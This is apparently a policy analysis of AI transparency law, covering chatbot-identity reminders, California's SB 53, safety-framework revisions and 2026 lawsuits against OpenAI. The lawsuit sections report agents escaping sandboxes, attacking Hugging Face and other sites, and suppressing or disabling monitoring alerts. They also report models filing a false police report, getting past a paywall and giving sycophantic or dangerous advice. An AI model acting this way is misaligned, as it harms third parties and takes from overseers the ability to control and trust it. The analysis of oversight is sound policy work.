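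The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot helps them. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their February 2026 opinion paper. They point out that users form strong attachments even though they know the chatbot is not human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge them or spread gossip at school. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could have the opposite of its intended effect.

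Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that a reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They would keep reminders but want to find out when they help and when a chatbot should withhold them, for example during a conversation about isolation.

Two studies support parts of this argument. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users attached emotional significance to chats they knew were artificial. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman afraid of losing her boyfriend told a chatbot that she felt sad to be talking to an AI because she had nobody else to turn to. Her comment makes it plausible that reminders cause distress, but it can't show how often they do.

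Some indirect evidence supports the other side. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days did not significantly affect people's social health or relationships overall. But participants who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Reminders might reduce that effect if they made the chatbot seem less human. They might also do nothing, because a person can know that a chatbot is software and still respond to it as a friend.

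Neither argument is based on a direct test of reminders. A useful trial would randomly vary whether and when users received them, and measure distress as well as attachment and time spent with the chatbot. It could also test a reminder that suggests a person or helpline to contact, since telling a lonely user only that the chatbot is not human doesn't give them anyone else to talk to.

### Why the two kinds of disclosure give different results

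In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves a person's best available choice. In the pool with six bad AI systems, participants who saw only names would do best to answer alone. Those who saw the badges could expect to earn 3 coins more per decision by using a system with a badge, so the badges were worth 3 coins per decision. If Erlei and colleagues had instead put the notice "This is an AI" on all ten systems, the notice would have been true and easy to understand but worth nothing, because it would not have helped anyone choose between the systems, or between AI and their own judgment.

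Many disclosures tell people that they are dealing with AI but don't give them the other information or options they need. A reader who learns that AI wrote a political message still doesn't know whether its claims are true, and a caller who learns that the customer-service agent is software gains little if the company offers no human alternative.

An identity disclosure is more useful when it gives someone a reason to act differently. For example, a person who gets a call that sounds like a relative asking for money can hang up if told that AI generated the voice. None of these experiments tested this kind of fraud. Disclosure could help a lot in such cases, but fraudsters are the people least likely to provide it.

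The experiments also measured different things. Erlei and colleagues paid people for correct answers, so they could see when information improved a decision. Most of the studies of AI labels measured opinions or trust, which often can't be scored as right or wrong. A better experiment would give people the same AI adviser and task, tell some of them only that it is an AI and others its error rate, and count how often each group follows bad advice. It would still not measure one benefit of identity disclosure, which is that some people simply want to know whether they are talking to a person.

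## Document reviews: what AI developers publish about safety

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing a biological attack and to follow them. Few chatbot users will read these plans. The most likely readers are researchers, campaigners and officials, so the plans protect the public mainly through what those readers can find out and do.

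### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's online copy of the enacted law, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

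The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, falls outside this definition.

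A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. It must then comply with the framework. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects, so a developer could choose a very high danger threshold as long as it described it accurately.

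When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must give the reason and keep the unredacted text for five years.

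Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. One example is a model that injures someone after its developer has lost control of it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public-records law, although the office must give lawmakers anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027.

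The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. FTC law has no such defence for honest mistakes. The Act's defence covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that fails to follow its framework.

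Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. People injured by a model would have to seek compensation under other laws.

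### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three states' laws and finds that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, also describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

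Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that Illinois's law requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices every year, whereas a California framework need only describe how the developer uses outside assessors. The governor signed the Illinois law in July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

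Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI must maintain a safety framework and reassess it at least once a year. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), they must also describe how and why they changed the framework, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. Thirty-four concern how the company built its main model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens afterwards. Two researchers independently score each item, and the company can then contest the result.

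The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that scored badly, and only seven companies submitted reports about themselves, compared with 14 the year before. Scores also fell at companies assessed in both years, by 2 points at Amazon, 14 at OpenAI and 29 at Meta, but those companies faced the new questions too. Individual disclosures provide the clearest evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute,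 energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies publish much more about their models' capabilities than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help companies sell their models, while risk results could increase their liability.

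Much of this information is hard to find. The researchers spent weeks searching for documents from the six companies that did not submit reports. An AI agent that searched separately found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 points per company. It also missed information they had found on about eight points per company. An ordinary user searching for a few minutes would find far less.

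The Index can also prompt companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index now publish this information, some of them because they were asked to for the Index. In this case, an intermediary got companies to publish information that no single customer could have demanded.

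The score counts what a company has published, whether or not the information is accurate. The researchers finished scoring before SB 53 took effect, so the results are a baseline for judging the law, but they don't test its effects.

### Changes that companies don't mention

A framework protects people only while its commitments remain in place, and companies often revise them. Zhu collected every available public version of the frameworks of 12 developers and compared successive versions, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its strength or the threshold that triggers it, then checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

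Eight revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or general type of commitment affected | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64 per cent "silent" changes combines the last two rows of the table. The 30 per cent figure is a better measure of complete silence. The table excludes xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of them.

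Google DeepMind's framework shows how a reader could be misled. The older version's threshold for models that speed up AI research referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The newer version gave no number and referred only to "historical rates", yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have roughly checked the old threshold against a measurement, but the new one leaves far more to the company's judgment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

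Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, weakened, removed or relocated them. By the stricter measure, companies did not mention 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The 75 per cent figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting each as a strengthening would lower it to about 48 per cent. Companies have weakened or removed many commitments and added many others, so a simple count can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

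AI models from Anthropic, whose own framework is in the sample, did much of the classification, and no person checked it independently of Zhu. The models often gave different answers on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64 per cent figure is less certain than the 30 per cent one.

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list every commitment it has altered. Developers did not list 60 per cent of altered commitments in revisions made before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in those made after. With only three revisions before and five after, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the new duty made companies more open. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, is a much better way to show changes. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

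### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Comparing two versions of a framework can't show whether the company followed either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to find out whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the first time it had done so. It described this as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

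OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. It said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests.

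The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led rankings for autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The published documents let outsiders spot the problem within days, which is a real success for mandated disclosure. Readers can form a view on what OpenAI had promised, but the documents could not settle the matter, because whether the model lacked autonomy depends on OpenAI's own tests and its staff's judgment. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a safety plan that it chooses and can change, and to be honest about it.

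In July 2026, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires specific safeguards before development continues. Outsiders had even less information in this case, because SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state in confidence.

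### Who can check a developer's claims

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on grounds that don't depend on users reading anything. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this by producing evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and it lets government bodies verify their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

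Some contributors now work for organisations that the law affects. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. They probably understand how the law works better than most people do, but they also have a stake in it.

If the defence is right, it hardly matters that few users open a framework, as long as somebody can check its claims. The table shows how much each group can check under SB 53.

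| Who | What they can examine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Published documents and the product | Little time or expertise |
| Researchers and watchdogs | The same, plus any older versions they can find | No access to internal tests or unreleased models |
| Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Mostly depends on what developers report |
| Attorney general | Complaints from employees, and evidence from a lawsuit | Needs grounds to suspect a violation |
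| Safety staff | Internal tests and discussions | The Act protects only some disclosures |

State officials are the only people outside the company who can compare a developer's confidential summaries with its public statements and notice a contradiction. But the Act doesn't give either office a right to inspect models or run its own tests, so officials may miss a mistake that the developer makes in both documents.

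Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is more critical. It criticises the lack of a robust requirement for outside verification and warns that the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group quotes the California report, which used the tobacco industry's history to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification. The law therefore does more to promote trust than to ensure verification.

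### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to internal records could check much more than a reader of public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits of a single system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Even the best current outside assessments do not make extensive use of non-public information, as audits in more established industries normally do.

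This may soon change. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has decided what they should check.

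The usefulness of an AI safety audit will depend largely on what the contract lets the auditor see and publish. Under New York City's hiring law, several auditors had clients who paid for a bias audit and then kept the results private. An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor could be tempted to do the same with a bad safety audit. The think tank Third Way would go further than auditing a company's practices. It wants independent experts to vet the most capable models before release, either through CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, or through private verification organisations like those proposed in two draft bills in Congress.

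### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need company employees to speak frankly to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

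*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

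Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which side is right. The accounts are also partly compatible, because a company can have good reasons for its confidentiality rules, and enforcing them can still make its staff more cautious with evaluators.

SB 53 offers limited help in such a dispute. It prohibits retaliation against safety employees who have reasonable cause to report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. METR is none of these, so even if Korbak's account is correct, this part of the Act would probably not cover ordinary conversations with an evaluator, although California's older whistleblower law still applies.

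### Do penalties make developers promise less?

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer rewrite it, so the legally safest response may be to replace "we will" with "we may". Developers that did this would comply fully with frameworks that promised little. Companies already have a similar reason to prefer puffery in their marketing.

In Zhu's figures, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them did not rise when the law took effect in January 2026. It was 78 per cent before and 72 per cent afterwards. Developers were evidently weakening their commitments before California could fine them for breaking any. The comparison can't rule out an effect, though, because companies could see the law coming in 2025, and one major weakening may matter more than ten minor ones.

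Anthropic made its largest revision in the later period, weakening 56 existing commitments, strengthening four and adding 26. The company explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, meaning those that applied regardless of what its competitors did. This suggests that competition can weaken a framework even when the law does not contribute.

The penalty is probably too small to explain much. Even a one-in-ten chance of the maximum $1 million penalty has an expected cost of only $100,000, which gives a company with several billion dollars in revenue little reason to delete a promise, or to keep one that costs $5 million to carry out. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws are likely to influence the company more.

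A weaker promise can help readers if the company was never going to keep the stronger one. It harms them when the company also drops a useful safeguard, or when they keep relying on wording the company has removed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. Such a list would show readers when a company had weakened a commitment, but it wouldn't prevent the change. To do that, the state would have to set minimum contents for the frameworks, and Singer and colleagues include how much detail a framework needs among the choices California still has to make.

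## A case in court: OpenAI's public statements about safety

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public and misleading people about how safely it tests its models. A state that sues can demand internal records, which ordinary readers of a developer's safety documents cannot do. The suit is only weeks old, and the state's claims about OpenAI's conduct have not been proven.

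### The assurances and the alleged conduct

California says that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had proper safeguards. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* paraphrases these assurances, so the left-hand column below follows the state's wording, not OpenAI's. "Agents" are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and "sandboxes" are isolated environments for testing them.

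| Assurance, as the state describes it | Conduct the state alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | By its own account, it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
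| Its sandboxes were strong enough to contain the models | Agents reached the public internet, and OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed its public models' protections during experiments and training |

OpenAI's exact words will matter. A promise of constant oversight is false if any test ran unmonitored, but a statement such as "we monitor our agents" could be true even if the monitoring missed the attack. It also matters whether people or AI systems did the monitoring. METR, the outside evaluator, has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), though a reader might well have taken "oversight" to mean monitoring by a person.

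The dates matter too. Suppose OpenAI called its sandboxes secure in March and first saw signs of an escape in June. The March statement could have been an honest mistake, but repeating it in July would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office about the 80 losses of control. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of tests. If there were a million tests (an invented figure), agents would have escaped in one of every 12,500 tests. A company might sincerely call that good containment, but it could not truthfully say that its sandboxes always contained the agents.

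A low rate does not help the organisations the agents reached. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists earlier cases at the software repository RubyGems, a German website called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

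The allegation about missing protections is the weakest evidence of deception. Developers have a legitimate reason to remove them for some tests, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The state's case is stronger if OpenAI failed to make up for the missing protections with better containment, or if it let the public think that the safeguards on its released products also applied in the laboratory.

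### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

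OpenAI had already said in August that it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights, the files that contain a trained model (quoted in Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). It was also spending more computing power on monitoring the models' written reasoning.

OpenAI's claim that other developers have the same problem has some support. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control.

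But this answers only part of California's case. If every lab struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. However, the same fact makes an escape easier to foresee and makes it harder to justify an assurance that the sandboxes were secure. Other developers' failures also don't show whether OpenAI described its own tests truthfully.

### Which statements can a court test?

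Promises to publish something are the easiest to check, because an outsider can look for the document. In September 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the allegation. The two sides could still disagree about what the promise covered.

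A specific claim about testing, such as constant oversight, is also a claim of fact, but outsiders can't check it. The state would need logs that show which tests ran, what the monitors recorded and when anyone looked. OpenAI's August statement is only partly specific. A court could establish whether the company restricted internet access, but the claim that its sandboxes are "more isolated" would be true even if they were only slightly more isolated than the old ones.

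"Appropriate safeguards" is closer to an opinion, because experts can disagree about what is appropriate. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case on statements of opinion, such a statement can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or is ignoring contrary evidence. *Omnicare* is an investor case, so a California court hearing a consumer claim would not have to follow it. The state alleges that OpenAI went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. An internal warning that the safeguards were inadequate for this, written before the company praised them, would be much better evidence than the attack itself.

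Pusateri's reply to the lawsuit included the sentence "We take misalignment seriously" (misalignment is when a model acts against its developer's intentions). The statement is almost certainly puffery. Even a complete record of the 80 incidents could hardly prove it false, since a company can take a problem seriously and still handle it badly.

### Two older laws, and why SB 53 fits badly

California is relying on laws that do not mention AI. Its Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. As under the FTC's test, the attorney general does not have to find anyone who relied on a company's statement.

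The other law concerns public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once, such as a blocked road or polluted air. The state argues that OpenAI's tests threaten anyone who depends on an internet connection. This claim depends on what the company did, so it would stand even if a judge decided that every statement by OpenAI was true or too vague to count. OpenAI could reply that it has since fixed the weaknesses and that a past attack is not a continuing danger. The state says that the company and others have identified similar attacks since July.

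The complaint's title page cites these two laws and not SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Breaching another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so a claim under that law could in principle rest on a breach of SB 53. But most of SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and the known harm at Hugging Face was far below its thresholds. Nobody has reported an injury from the attack, so OpenAI may not have had to report it as a loss of control either.

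SB 53 might still apply, because it also covers false statements about the *risk* of a catastrophe. If the attack showed that OpenAI's models could cause a billion-dollar disaster, a false assurance about containing them might violate the Act even though no disaster happened. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but that would breach SB 53 only if those policies were commitments in its published safety framework. OpenAI could invoke the Act's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith.

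In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). This counts in the company's favour, though an amended law would also bind its competitors and would not normally apply to what OpenAI did in July.

### ChatGPT and the word "safe"

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a different kind of safety claim on 1 June 2026, before the attack. It accused them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan several killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Florida also says that users lost critical-thinking skills and that children became addicted.

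At least eight states had sued OpenAI by October. They allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, including by encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. According to Boone, they also say the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

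"Safe" is harder to classify as praise or a claim of fact than "constant oversight". No product is harmless, so a reasonable adult might treat the word as ordinary praise. It means more to a parent deciding whether to let a 13-year-old use a chatbot, especially if the company also mentions protections for children. OpenAI's reply is partly a claim of fact, because a court can find out whether the protections exist. A parent would also need to know how often they work.

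In Florida's complaint, the Attorney General makes allegations about the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge, and all the others "upon information and belief", which means the state thinks they are true but can't yet vouch for them directly. An advertisement that calls ChatGPT safe is easy to find, but it is much harder to prove that the chatbot caused a death, because the person may have been suicidal before the conversation or had other reasons to act.

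Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for conduct it calls reckless and wilful. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the business. If the state can show that Altman read such a warning before publicly calling ChatGPT safe, that would be strong evidence of deception, but a warning that never reached him would be much weaker evidence.

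According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that its GPT-4o model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", a fault known as sycophancy. The same article cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio doesn't show how often the "yes" was wrong, since the right answer to many questions is yes. The admission is better evidence, but mainly about the period after OpenAI knew of the fault. To show that earlier safety claims were dishonest, Florida would need evidence of what the company knew when it made them.

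### The federal inquiry

The FTC is also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and wants their marketing materials as well as their incident records. It needs both for a deception case, because an incident alone does not show that a company misled its customers.

The nonprofits' complaint cites press reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false report, which officials connected to an unsolved murder, and that its Claude model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Neither incident necessarily involved a false promise. An FTC case would depend on what Anthropic had told customers about controlling its models and whether that affected their decision to use them.

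An inquiry into several companies can deal with one of OpenAI's objections better than a suit against a single company can. If the FTC asks every developer the same questions, it can compare how often each loses control of its agents, what each tells the public and how quickly each warns the organisations affected. Customers would learn from the comparison only if the FTC published it.

### What each remedy would do

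California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, pay penalties and give up profits from the conduct. The table shows what each remedy could do for three groups.

| Remedy | Users who read the safety claims | Users who did not | Third parties such as Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading statements | More accurate claims, or vaguer ones | Little, unless an intermediary uses the better information | Little |
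| Changes to testing | Some protection | The same protection | The most protection, if the changes work |
| Civil penalties | Deterrence, but no compensation | The same | The same |
| Surrender of profits | Money only if a court directs it to them | The same | The same |

Court-ordered changes to testing would do the most for people who never read a safety document. Reading every system card OpenAI published would have given Hugging Face no control over how OpenAI ran its tests. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes a similar argument, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Such court orders would act as safety regulation, and a judge would have to decide how strong a sandbox should be without a detailed legal standard.

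The state seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of a million Californians (an invented number) who saw a misleading assurance, the total would be $2.5 billion. The second method would make OpenAI much more careful about what it says to large audiences, but not necessarily about how it tests its models.

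The profits would also be hard to calculate. OpenAI earns nothing when an experimental model attacks another company's servers. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money by skimping on safeguards, or that it won customers with false assurances, but the state would need to separate those gains from the rest of the company's revenue.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking monetary damages. But the complaint's title lists only abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", so victims may get no compensation from this case. Hugging Face can probably afford its own lawyers, since Nvidia bought it in September for roughly $13 billion (Slashdot, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026). The volunteers who run a small website may get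 no help paying for repairs.

The nonprofits' suit could not lead to civil penalties, because only public prosecutors can collect them under the Unfair Competition Law. The law also requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show a financial loss, which the nonprofits may struggle to do unless they bought a product or suffered an attack.

In the ChatGPT cases, an order for OpenAI to stop calling the chatbot safe could help a parent who reads about the product before giving a child access. It would do little for a teenager who already uses ChatGPT and has never seen the marketing. An order to change how ChatGPT responds to talk of suicide would help that teenager, and an order to stop it from helping users plan violence would help potential victims who have never used it.

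### Do these suits discourage companies from admitting incidents?

OpenAI's own disclosures supply much of the evidence against it. In early October 2026 the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California cites both in its complaint. The state also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company should have foreseen this one.

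After reading that complaint, a lawyer might well advise another developer to publish less, but the state also attacks OpenAI for secrecy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. The state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, since a letter to a hacked organisation can describe weaknesses that other attackers could use. That reason is much weaker for withholding details from a state investigator, who can keep the letter confidential.

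The suit's two legal claims also give companies opposite incentives on disclosure. If OpenAI had told the public in June that its agents sometimes escaped, the state would have had much less basis for calling the company's assurances deceptive. But the same admission would have strengthened the nuisance claim by proving that OpenAI knew of the danger and continued testing. Disclosure therefore protects a company best if the company also stops the dangerous activity or makes it safe.

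A company's incentive to hide an incident depends largely on whether anyone else would reveal it. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a developer $20 million in lawsuits, and that hiding it costs $50 million if it comes out. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent (20 ÷ 50). An attack on another company is likely to come out, because the victim may notice it, as Hugging Face did. An escape that damages only the developer's own systems might have a 5 per cent chance of discovery, so hiding it would cost $2.5 million on average. Lawsuits therefore most discourage developers from disclosing internal incidents and near misses, even though disclosure could help other developers prevent an attack.

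OpenAI was still publishing about safety when California sued. A nonprofit had already sued it in September, alleging that it knew before the attack that its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI published its October report after the subpoena, and its research on supervision about a month later. This is evidence against a strong chilling effect, but only from one company over a few weeks. OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway, or published them to show regulators that it was cooperating. Its reports after November will be a better test, because it has now seen a state use the earlier ones against it.

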